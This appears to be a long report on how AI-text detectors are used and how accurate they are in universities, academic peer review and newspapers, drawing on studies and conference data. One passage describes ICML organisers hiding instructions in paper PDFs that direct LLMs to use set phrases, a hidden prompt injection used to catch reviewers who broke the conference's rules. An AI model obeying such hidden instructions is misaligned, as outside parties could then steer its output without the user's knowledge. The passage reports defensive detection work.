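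By October 2026, American universities were generally retreating from AI detectors, according to Chopra's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026). Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes Yale's teaching centre, which "doesn't endorse the use of AI detection software", and reports Cornell's view that detection is unlikely to provide a workable solution. The University of Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's detector in September 2025. According to Sacra's *Waterloo Ends Turnitin AI Detection*, the university's own tests were inconclusive, and the tool had rated some human writing as entirely AI-generated. Curtin University in Australia switched off Turnitin's detector at the start of 2026.

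Universities have also left Turnitin for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) explains that the Canadian university ended its Turnitin licence after budget cuts led it to review its software, though it also had doubts about privacy, equity and how well the tool worked. It had never enabled the AI detector. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that the University of Southampton in England will leave after the 2026–27 academic year because Turnitin proposed terms that would have let it train AI on students' work. Turnitin denies the accusation. The number of universities that have dropped Turnitin is therefore a poor measure of their views on AI detection.

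Teachers still suspect students when a detector is switched off, and their own judgment is often worse than the detector's. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* cites a 2024 study by Fleckenstein and colleagues in which experienced teachers correctly identified only 38% of AI-generated essays. It also cites a 2025 study by Kofinas and colleagues in which markers gave some genuine work lower marks because it seemed too perfect. Davis's memo notes that even experts who often use AI can wrongly flag 4% or more of human texts, a higher rate than the one it cites against Turnitin. Sydney, which has never given its staff detectors, tells markers to resist their instincts about how a student produced the work. It can do that because it allows AI in all unsupervised assessments, as long as students acknowledge it, whereas a university that forbids AI in coursework still needs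 a way to enforce the rule.

### Who still uses them

Turnitin has more than 16,000 institutional customers. Undark (2025) reported that these included nearly three-quarters of California's community colleges and all but one of the California State University campuses. Not every customer buys the AI detector, but Sacra reports that California State paid an extra $163,000 for it in 2025. Some universities that keep the detector advise staff to use it cautiously. The University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* tells instructors that the tool provides "information, not an indictment".

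Detectors are also common in American schools. In a national survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, reported by NPR in 2025, more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used one during the previous school year. In a separate survey from spring 2025, described in Token Runner, only 18% of public-school teachers said their school had specific policies or guidelines on generative AI. The surveys covered different groups of teachers, but together they suggest that many teachers check students' work for AI without a clear school rule about what is allowed. A student whose work is flagged in such a school could have used an LLM without breaking any rule.

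### Hearings and court cases

According to Davis, a third of Washington State's hearing-board cases about improper AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted a detector's result with no other evidence. Some instructors therefore took students to a hearing on evidence that the university's own policy treated as insufficient. The flags in these cases weren't necessarily wrong, since a student who did use an LLM would have been cleared on the same grounds. The published response to the faculty post maintains that instructors generally don't rely on a detector alone. That can be true despite Davis's figure, because the hearing boards see only a small and contested selection of cases.

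When an accusation rests only on a detector, honest students go through a needless hearing, and instructors with a justified suspicion lose their case. An instructor who has other evidence should show it to the student. The OIA's *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* advises that a university comparing an essay with a student's earlier work should tell the student which pieces it is using, so that the student can explain any change of approach. It also recommends considering whether a disability or language difference affected the student's understanding of which uses of AI were allowed.

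Two American court rulings show how much evidence beyond a detector's result matters. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), the parents of a Massachusetts high-school student asked a federal court to make the school raise a grade and clear the student's record. Turnitin had flagged the student's history project, and the teacher had then looked for other evidence. The revision history showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours, and the project cited books that don't exist. The court refused the parents' request. Because they had asked for a preliminary injunction, the court had to decide only whether the family was likely to win.

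A New York court reached the opposite result in *Newby v. Adelphi University*. After Turnitin flagged a history essay, the university found the student guilty of using AI, which the student denied. The court held that the finding had no valid basis and ordered the university to clear the student's record. This was a serious criticism, because New York courts normally overturn a private university's disciplinary decisions only if they were arbitrary or broke the university's own rules. Both rulings came from trial courts and do not bind other courts.

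### One lecturer's classes

Joseph Reagle, who teaches communication at Northeastern University in Boston, has published rare figures from before and after a lecturer started enforcing a ban. For *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* (2026), he ran Pangram on a sample of 578 of the 2,354 short reading responses that students had written for the same course since 2019. The test cost about $30.

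| Term | Responses tested | Flagged as AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 to autumn 2022 | 278 | 0 |
| Spring 2023 | 50 | 3 (6%) |
| Autumn 2023 | 50 | 3 (6%) |
| Spring 2024 | 50 | 13 (26%) |
| Spring 2025 | 50 | 9 (18%) |
| Autumn 2025 | 50 | 21 (42%) |
| Spring 2026 | 50 | 3 (6%) |

Pangram flagged none of the 278 responses from before ChatGPT. By the rule of three, its false positive rate on this kind of writing is probably below about 1.1%, though the limit should be somewhat higher because each student wrote several responses. Even a rate of 2% would produce only about one wrong flag in a sample of 50, so false positives can't explain the 21 flags in autumn 2025. Most of the flagged responses very probably contained LLM-generated text. The dip between spring 2024 and spring 2025 is small enough to be due to chance.

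In spring 2026, Reagle ran Pangram on every response and told students so. He gave zeros for responses that AI had written and referred students who lied about it to the university's conduct office. He also required a link to each text's version history and reviewed how the drafts had developed. The share of responses that Pangram flagged fell from 42% to 6%. With 50 responses from each term, the true fall was probably between about 20 and 50 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

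Reagle doesn't know whether his policy made students stop using LLMs, for fear of getting caught, or taught them to hide it better. He used Pangram both to enforce the rule and to measure the result, so a student who had learned to get past it would look just like one who had stopped. An unprecedented number of students also dropped his courses in the first week during 2025–26, after he had explained the policy, and they may have been the most likely to use an LLM. The sample includes only responses that were still on students' web pages, and students who got a zero may have deleted or rewritten theirs. He also introduced detection, penalties and version histories together, so the detector's effect can't be separated from that of the other measures.

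A lecturer who teaches several sections of one course could separate some of these effects by requiring version histories in every section and announcing the detector in only half. A short supervised writing task would then show whether students in the sections with the announcement had learned more. Reagle's figures come from one class, so they don't allow that comparison, but they show that detected use can rise to four in ten responses when enforcement is weak, and can fall within a single term.

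Under the policy, Reagle received his lowest teaching evaluations since at least 2019, which he thinks had to do with students' resentment of the enforcement. Although he trusts his detector and the number of flags fell sharply, he considers the arrangement untenable. He plans to stop marking written responses and instead have students share a question, insight or connection from the reading, along with easy quizzes in class.

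### Exams, oral defences and drafts

Reagle's quizzes are a small example of what the regulator now recommends. In November 2026 the regulator urged English universities to consider returning to in-person, closed-book exams, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). It also accepts presentations, performances and practical tests. These methods have different drawbacks from a detector and measure different things.

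| Method | Main cost | Where it works | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | A few cents per text, plus time to follow up flags | Typed prose of reasonable length, including online courses | Whether the wording looks LLM-generated |
| Supervised exam | Rooms, invigilators and arrangements for disabled students | Courses whose students can attend | What students can do unaided in a few hours |
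| Oral defence | Examiners' time for each student | Small classes, or a sample of a large one | Whether students can explain their work |
| Assessed drafts | Time to read several versions | Most written coursework, including online | How the text developed, if the record is genuine |

A supervised exam is the only one of the four that largely prevents the use of an LLM. But it can't test whether a student can spend six weeks finding sources, changing their mind and rewriting a bad argument. Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) quotes a provost who used those words and said that such exams test students' skills poorly. Scarfe and colleagues note that take-home exams rely less on memorising and are easier for people with mental health conditions or duties at home. Take-home exams are also cheaper to run, which matters to universities short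 of money.

An oral defence can show whether a student understands an essay, whoever wrote it, which is closer to what the university wants to know than a detector's result. But oral defences take time. The largest module in the Reading test had 295 students, and a 15-minute conversation with each would take about 74 hours. Questioning a random tenth of the class would take about seven hours per assignment, and a student who used an LLM for ten assignments would have a 65% chance of being questioned about at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Random selection also means that an invitation carries no accusation. A lecturer who used a detector to choose students would reach more LLM users in the same number of hours, but an invitation would then imply suspicion.

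Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, objects that oral exams favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. Goldbach, who founded a company that sells software for documenting how people write, would rather assess the drafting process. He argues that a paraphrasing tool can't fake the way an argument falls apart and gets rebuilt over several drafts. This claim is too strong, because the University of Sydney warns that common AI tools can easily generate drafts and revision histories. Marking drafts is still useful, because students get comments while they can use them, and faking a convincing history takes more effort than pasting in an answer.

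Another option is to set questions that LLMs answer badly. An Open University study recommends putting effort into this instead of detection. FE Week reported that 43 markers in the study graded almost 1,000 scripts and flagged those they suspected were AI-generated. The assignments most resistant to AI included writing for a particular audience and reflecting on the student's own work practice. These may not stay resistant, because LLMs keep improving and students can describe their workplace in the prompt. In 2023, Vanderbilt suggested setting questions about current events, which chatbots then knew little about, but this stopped working once chatbots could search the web.

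Some universities no longer try to police AI use in coursework. The University of Bath uses what Fleming and Harrison-Graves call a two-lane model, in which an assessment either is held in a closed, AI-free setting or assumes that students will use AI. At Sydney, which has a similar system, only the secure assessments verify that students have learned what their degree requires. Neither kind of assessment needs a detector, because the secure ones are supervised and the others allow AI.

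This model eliminates the essay that students write at home, without AI, for a mark. That may be a loss if people learn to think through a subject by writing such essays. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that universities can secure their assessments without scrapping coursework. They could keep setting essays for practice and feedback while basing the degree on supervised work. Students would gain less by cheating on an essay that doesn't count, but a busy student would also have less reason to write it.

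All this takes money and staff time. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, agrees that detection is a dead end for universities but points out that most are redesigning their teaching without much funding or a clear plan. She finds the regulator's advice stronger on what to do than on how to do it. The instructors at Washington State said that some programmes, particularly online ones that require a lot of writing, can't easily move to in-person assessment. Their students may live hundreds of miles from an exam hall. A detector can still help there if a flag leads to a video call about the essay, but the lecturer needs time to make the call.

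## Research papers and peer review

Journals and conferences rely mostly on unpaid researchers to review each other's work. Someone with an LLM can now produce a plausible paper in minutes, and several experts may each spend hours reviewing it before they find that nobody thought it through. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. According to ICLR's retrospective, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews that year, an average of more than four each.

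A review written by an LLM doesn't give the editor the expert judgment they wanted. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) cites the economist Alex Imas's argument that if an LLM's judgment is good enough, the conference should run the LLM itself instead of asking reviewers. If it isn't, he argues, somebody has to check the generated review, which takes about as much work as reviewing the paper. Emi adds that many authors will have asked a chatbot for comments before submitting, so they learn little from getting the same comments again.

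### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. For 2026, the track's chairs required the final paper to be "substantially written by human authors", with AI used only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes. Authors could still use AI in their research, but they had to declare any use and attest that they had followed the rule. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, a post published by NeurIPS (2026), the chairs reported that they rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and requested evidence of compliance for another 123 (12.7%).

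The chairs were mainly concerned about reviewers' time. Generated text can drift from what its authors meant, and reviewers then have to work out whether it makes sense. They accepted that an author might use AI only to rephrase their own ideas and check every line, but a reader can't tell that from the paper.

The chairs used Pangram 3.3.2, which by default splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. The chairs ran the same test on papers from other years and venues.

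| Papers | Number | Scoring at least 50% | Scoring at least 90% | Scoring 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

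Many papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, read like position papers. The 159 from 2022 predate ChatGPT, and none scored even 50%. By the rule of three, the true false positive rate for such papers could still be as high as 1.9%. At that rate, if people had written all 969 or so position papers, about 18 would have wrongly scored above 50%, so false positives on human prose can't account for more than about a tenth of the 178 rejections. The real number is probably much smaller, since Pangram found a far lower rate in its own tests on academic writing.

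The low scores at FAccT in 2025 are less informative because they come from accepted papers, and reviewers may have already rejected the worst AI writing. The NeurIPS datasets track is a fairer comparison because the chairs sampled submissions. The share of submissions there scoring at least 90% also rose more than tenfold in a year, but it remained far below the share among position papers. Position papers need no experiments, which probably makes them easier to generate.

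### Shorter windows

Pangram can flag a whole 300-word window because of one generated paragraph, so the chairs worried that the results would exaggerate some authors' use of AI. When they ran it again with windows of about 100 words, the share of position papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

Some of that fall occurred because the detector missed more AI text with shorter windows. The chairs tested this by scoring ten position papers written by ChatGPT. With default windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, the average was 91% and three fell below 90%. With 50-word windows, the average was 62% and none reached 90%, so the chairs settled on 100 words. If the papers in the original 42.7% had all been like these ten, about 30% of submissions would still have scored at least 90% with 100-word windows. Only 12.7% did, which suggests that many of the papers mixed human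 and AI writing, or that their AI text was harder to detect than ChatGPT's unedited output.

The chairs also tested whether Pangram would flag the kinds of help their rule allowed. They took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 edit or replace it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permissible edits, which included proofreading and light copy-editing, but it flagged the clearly forbidden uses, such as writing a passage from a one-sentence plan. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage that was at least 80% human-written, Pangram never flagged the result.

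Ten passages are very few for a test on which 301 papers depended. If Pangram made no mistakes on ten copy-edited passages, its true error rate on such passages could still be about 26%. Occasional errors on single windows would not get a paper rejected, because rejection requires a high share of flagged windows. But an author who has an LLM copy-edit the whole paper might trigger the same error on every page, and the ten passages can't rule that out. A few hundred old papers, copy-edited in full by several LLMs, would have been a much better test and little work given the stakes.

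### Thresholds and the burden of proof

| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another paper rejected | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Evidence requested | 123 |

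These scores must come from the 100-word windows, because about 415 papers scored at least 90% with default windows, more than the 301 that faced any action. But the FAccT scores in the earlier table come from default windows, so the control doesn't directly test the procedure the chairs used to reject papers.

The 50% threshold is the riskiest. The chairs treated a declaration of no AI use as evidence of dishonesty if Pangram flagged the paper. But an author who wrote every word would make the same declaration, so the lowest threshold applies to the people a false positive would hurt most. The FAccT result is some reassurance, since no human-written paper there reached 50%.

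The condition about other papers is also weak, because Pangram will tend to flag every paper by someone whose natural style triggers it. Solo authorship may be a better clue, though many people write alone for ordinary reasons. *An analysis of AI-generated content*, a later study that used the same detector and thresholds on a different set of papers, found that solo-authored papers and those by repeat first authors tended to be more AI-generated than average.

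Authors could not appeal the 178 rejections "under standard circumstances". For the other 123 papers, authors had until 15 June 2026 to send a link to the paper's version history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's biggest edits, and the final one. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that humans had checked its work. The chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence.

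This puts the burden of proof on the authors, whereas the ombudsman for English and Welsh students puts it on the university. The chairs argue that the research community shouldn't have to separate careful AI users from careless ones, and that people who use AI heavily should keep records. That rule would be reasonable if announced in advance, but the 2026 policy had only asked authors for a declaration, and someone who wrote offline or overwrote old drafts couldn't go back and create a history. An author who used no AI would have no "before" and "after" versions to identify. Still, losing a conference submission is a milder penalty than a misconduct finding because the author can submit elsewhere, so a lower standard of proof is easier to defend.

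### Objections and the aftermath

Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes a Reddit complaint from someone whose paper the track had rejected, and a wider argument over the closed-source detector, false positives and circular reasoning. The complaint about circularity has some force. To show that a particular paper broke the rule, the chairs had only Pangram's scores, the declarations and the authors' other submissions, and those submissions counted against an author partly because of their own Pangram scores. The old FAccT papers and the ten generated ones provide an independent check, because the chairs knew where those came from. A closed detector is also easier to accept if outsiders can test it, as several research groups have done with Pangram.

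Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, object that an author told only that a detector returned 0.87 has nothing specific to rebut. They want a venue to state which rule it thinks the author broke, what evidence it has and how often its test is wrong. They also want it to decide, before it looks at any cases, how many false accusations it will tolerate. The NeurIPS chairs chose their window length after seeing how many papers the default would catch. That choice spared many authors, but the chairs never stated a target error rate for their thresholds.

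Even with an error-free detector, the rule itself could be unwise. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, imagines that 40% of authors think and write for themselves, 40% leave most of both to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. Pangram would flag nearly everyone in the last two groups, so two-thirds of the flagged papers would come from people who had left most of the thinking to AI. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as accepting an unacceptable one, a flag justifies rejection only when that share is above two-thirds, and this example is right at that threshold. If the third group grows to 25% and the first shrinks to 35%, the share falls to 62%, and the chairs shouldn't reject on a flag alone.

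These percentages are invented, as Jessica says. Both groups of AI users had broken the NeurIPS rule, so the model is about whether to have such a rule. Jessica thinks a flood of poor AI papers currently does science more harm than discouraging people from writing with AI would.

NeurIPS's June newsletter repeated the figures of 178 and 123. The conference does not seem to have published how many of the 123 authors supplied convincing evidence, which would be very useful for other venues to know. If most did, the 80% threshold was too low to justify rejection. A low number would be harder to interpret, because some honest authors may have had no records or may have withdrawn.

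### Machine-written reviews at ICLR

The best-known estimate for reviews comes from Pangram, a company that sells a detector. In November 2025, Emi reported that Pangram's EditLens model, which rates how much of a text AI wrote or edited, had classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews (15,899) as fully AI-generated. It found some AI involvement in more than half. As a control, Pangram ran the model on ICLR's 2022 reviews and it rated none of them fully AI-generated, so it is unlikely that many of the 15,899 were written without AI.

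It is much less clear how many of those reviewers let AI judge the paper. Emi points out that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and argues that a reviewer who used AI only for the wording would have given the same score as anyone else. But reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't, perhaps by being less experienced or more generous, and their scores could differ for that reason.

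*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect whether a review's ideas came from a person or an LLM. The method has several LLMs review the same paper, breaks each review into separate claims, and measures how closely the claims in the review being tested match those in the LLM reviews. LLMs tend to make the same points about a paper, while people make more unusual ones, even if they later have an LLM polish the text. In tests on reviews from known sources, the method labelled under 1% of human reviews and under 3.5% of LLM-polished ones as fully AI-generated.

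They then applied both methods to reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers.

| Verdict | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human, refined by an LLM | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

The true shares for these reviews are unknown. Sem-Detect's 5% for generated reviews is probably too low, since it caught only about two-thirds of generated reviews from LLMs it hadn't trained on. Correcting for that alone would raise the figure to 7% or 8%, still far below 24%. Its 61% for refined reviews is probably too high, because it mislabelled 35% of purely human reviews as refined in the earlier tests. Much of the remaining gap may come from reviewers who had their own opinions and asked an LLM to write them up. EditLens can rate such a review as fully AI-generated because it measures the wording. So 21% is a fair estimate of the share of reviews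 that an LLM mostly worded, but the share in which it also supplied the opinions could be much smaller.

A conference that cares about the opinions in a review can go wrong by punishing reviewers for the wording. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia give the example of a reviewer who pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot and then writes the whole review without AI. Sharing the manuscript breaks most venues' rules, but a detector would not flag the review. A reviewer who drafts a careful review and has an LLM correct the English has usually done nothing wrong, but is more likely to be flagged.

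ICLR used detectors more cautiously than the NeurIPS track did. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, which reviews both flagged as entirely LLM-written. The area chairs considered this when judging whether a review was poor. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews lost their place in the pool, as in earlier years. For papers, ICLR said it would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. At least three people checked every paper that its software flagged for invented references, and rejected authors could still appeal. This protects authors better than a detector threshold does, but it takes up much of the time detection is supposed to save.

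*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, detected LLM use by some reviewers without judging style. The organisers hid instructions in the papers' PDFs telling LLMs to use certain phrases. This exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use an LLM, and the organisers rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

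### A ban at the cancer journals

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 sets of reviewer comments from the American Association for Cancer Research's ten journals, covering 2021 to 2024. On texts from before ChatGPT, it wrongly flagged 0.22% of abstracts, 0.07% of methods sections and 0.03% of reviews. In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviews. At the earlier error rates, no more than about one in a hundred of the 2024 flags should be wrong.

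The journals banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale write that the number of flagged reviews then fell by more than 50%, but they give the numbers as 46 and 34, a fall of only 26%. HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review* also says that flagged reviews fell by half. If 46 and 34 are right, the drop could be due to chance. Either way, the number rose again in 2024, when the detector flagged 348 reviews, an average of 87 per quarter and nearly twice the number before the ban. The ban didn't stop reviewers from using AI, though there might have been even more flagged reviews without it, since use was rising everywhere. The study doesn't mention any penalties for breaking the ban.

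Editors were considerably more likely to reject papers with AI-generated text before sending them to reviewers. This held wherever the authors worked, so foreign affiliations alone don't explain it. The papers may have been worse, or editors may have disliked the style. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI, and the detector couldn't distinguish text that AI had generated from text it had translated or edited. If the journals had rejected every flagged abstract, they would have turned away many researchers who only wanted help with their English.

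### What authors admit

Few authors tell journals how they used AI, and if they did, journals wouldn't need detectors. Alves (2025), in *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years*, reports from a congress on peer review that only 5.7% of 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group journals disclosed any AI use after disclosure became mandatory, while surveys put actual use as high as 76%. At the JAMA Network's journals, 2.7% of 82,829 submissions disclosed it. At the AACR journals, fewer than 25% of authors disclosed using AI, presumably counting only those whose abstracts the detector had flagged. In a survey of 159 reviewers in China, nearly 60% had used AI for reviewing, and only 29% had declared it.

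Some authors may not declare AI use because they don't think using an LLM to fix their grammar counts. Others may fear that a declaration will count against them. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn that authors will declare less if a venue doesn't say what it will do with the information. The NeurIPS chairs gave authors a reason to declare AI use by not applying the lowest threshold to papers that scored between 50% and 80% if their authors had declared it.

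Journals don't always act on a missing declaration. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes three requests in two months to review papers that he judged to be largely AI-written. All three journals required disclosure, and the authors had disclosed either nothing or less than they should have. Munger told the editors, who said they would do nothing and that he could mention it in a critical review. In his title, Munger proposes judging papers on their quality instead, but a reviewer has to spend time reading a paper to find out that it's bad.

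An editor can also ask authors about their work. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article in Chinese, describes a trial at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that were due for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. Shah spoke to the authors in the other seven cases, and in three of those they couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. The journal still rejected all ten papers.

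The trial can't show how common such authors are, because Shah chose from papers that were already likely to be rejected. At half an hour each, conversations about the 123 papers in doubt at NeurIPS would have taken about 62 hours. They also wouldn't have enforced that track's rule, since an author can fully understand a paper that an LLM wrote.

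## Journalism and publishing

Detectors look for signs that an LLM wrote a text and don't check whether it is accurate, but the news and book trades still use them in several ways. Editors screen articles, columns and manuscripts from outsiders. Researchers audit what newspapers have already printed, ratings companies look for websites that mass-produce articles, and the newsletter platform Substack lets readers check a text for themselves.

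Editors care about authorship partly because they can't re-report every story. They trust that the reporter spoke to the people quoted, and an LLM can invent a convincing quotation. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Did I Really Say That?* describes fake quotes and citations as a growing menace in journalism and academia, and gives as an example AI distortions in the work of a very senior European journalist. Readers of an opinion column expect its judgments to be the named author's. A novelist may invent everything, but the publisher still has a commercial interest in who wrote the book. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) explains that American copyright law doesn't protect machine-generated material without sufficient human authorship.

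Detectors only partly address these worries. Requarth argues in *Detect and Punish* that policing prose catches the most visible use of AI and distracts from its influence earlier in the work. A columnist who gets an argument from a chatbot and writes it up in their own words will probably pass a detector's check.

### An audit of 1,500 newspapers

The best evidence on how much AI text American newspapers publish comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Between 15 June and 15 September 2025, they collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers, taking up to 50 recent articles from each paper about twice a week. They started from a list of 6,175 papers and mostly kept those with a working news feed, so the sample is not random.

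Pangram 2.0 checked every article in the study and labelled 5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or 9.1% in total. A mixed label doesn't show whether a reporter used an LLM to draft the flagged parts or only to polish them.

| Articles from summer 2025 | Labelled AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All 1,528 newspapers | 9.1% |
| Papers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
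| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |
| News in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* | 0.71% |
| Opinion in the same three papers | 4.56% |

The gap between local and national papers is real, but a minority of small papers with very high rates account for much of it. When Russell and colleagues compared papers instead of articles, the median small paper had 2.9% of its articles flagged and the median large one 1.8%. They had circulation figures for only about half the articles, and most of those figures dated from around 2019. Rates also varied by owner. Two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was below 1%. Weather stories had the highest rate of any topic, about 28%, and stories about war and conflict had one of the lowest, about 4%.

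To test whether Pangram was reacting to machine translation, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran Pangram on the translations. Of the 100 articles it had rated human in English, it flagged 4 in Spanish and 28 in Japanese. Most of the published non-English articles that Pangram had flagged were in Spanish, so machine translation of human reporting can't explain most of the 31%.

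The researchers also ran Pangram on 44,803 opinion pieces that the three national papers published between August 2022 and September 2025. The share flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Most of the flagged writers were occasional guests, such as politicians, executives and scientists, while veteran columnists had rates below 0.5%. About 86% of the flagged pieces from summer 2025 were mixed, so guests may more often have had an LLM improve their own draft than asked it for a whole column.

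Newspapers rarely tell readers when AI helped write an article. In a sample of 200 articles flagged by Pangram, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed AI use. Of those newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it, and two prohibited it. Papers have a reason not to disclose AI use, because readers trust an article less when they learn that a machine wrote it, according to research cited by Russell and colleagues. The EU's labelling duty wouldn't change this much even if it applied, because it exempts text under editorial control.

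### Could false positives explain the 9%?

Pangram puts its detector's false positive rate on news at 0.001%, or one article in 100,000. Russell and colleagues ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when very few writers had access to a capable LLM. It flagged 5 of them, or 0.10%, which is a hundred times the company's figure. The true rate for such pieces could plausibly be as high as 0.23%.

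| Assumed false positive rate | Wrong flags in 186,507 articles, at most | Share of the 17,059 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (Pangram's figure for news) | 2 | 0.01% |
| 0.10% (measured on old opinion pieces) | 187 | 1% |
| 0.23% (upper limit from those pieces) | 429 | 3% |
| 1% (a deliberately pessimistic guess) | 1,865 | 11% |

The headline result holds under all of these assumptions. The 0.71% figure for national news is less certain. If Pangram wrongly flags 0.10% of human articles, about one in seven of its flags on national news is wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.23%, about one in three is wrong.

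A comparison with GPTZero shows that a total can be sound even when many individual verdicts are in doubt. The researchers gave GPTZero 500 articles Pangram had rated human and 500 it had rated AI-generated. GPTZero gave the same rating to 490 of the first group but only 392 of the second. If those proportions held for the whole collection, including the mixed articles, GPTZero would drop about 3,700 of Pangram's flags and add about 3,400 of its own. The total would still be about 9%, but the two detectors would rate some 7,000 articles differently.

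Pangram's two founders, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, co-wrote the study, and their company gains customers when newspapers worry about AI. That is a good reason for people with no stake in the result to repeat the study. The old opinion pieces are still a fair control because anyone can run them through a detector again. The error rate would have to be dozens of times higher than the rate measured on those pieces to overturn the study's main finding.

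### Flags and invented claims

Russell and colleagues fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one invented claim in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human. The errors included made-up quotes, wrong statistics and misdated events. One newspaper's article about its own history said it came out in print five days a week, when it came out twice a week.

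This doesn't prove that the LLMs caused all the extra errors. Newspapers that rely heavily on AI may also have fewer editors, so they might print more mistakes whoever wrote the articles. Comparing flagged and unflagged articles from the same newspaper would help separate the two causes.

Even if AI is entirely to blame, a detector would miss most articles with invented claims. In 10,000 articles like those in the audit, Pangram would label about 524 AI-generated, and about 215 of those would contain an invented claim. It would label about 9,085 human, and about 454 of those would contain one. Leaving aside mixed articles, Pangram would flag only about a third of the articles with invented claims. The samples are small, so the true share could be anywhere from a sixth to a half. An editor with time to check only ten articles should start with the flagged ones, but can't assume the rest are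 free of invented claims.

A flagged article may also contain real reporting. Of the flagged articles with a quotation longer than 50 words, 76% had at least one such quotation that Pangram rated human. Conversely, about 3% of the articles that Pangram rated human contained a quotation that it rated AI-written. A press officer may have supplied such a quotation without telling the reporter that AI wrote it.

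### Sites that mass-produce articles

A content farm publishes large numbers of cheap articles to attract clicks and advertising, and LLMs have made it much cheaper to run one. Fast Company Middle East cites an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that AI-generated articles now make up roughly half of everything published online. This figure is a share of articles rather than of readership, and many of the articles may have almost no audience. But some do reach people. Pangram's *Press Coverage* page lists a November 2025 Press Gazette report that fake AI stories were topping the rankings in Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles.

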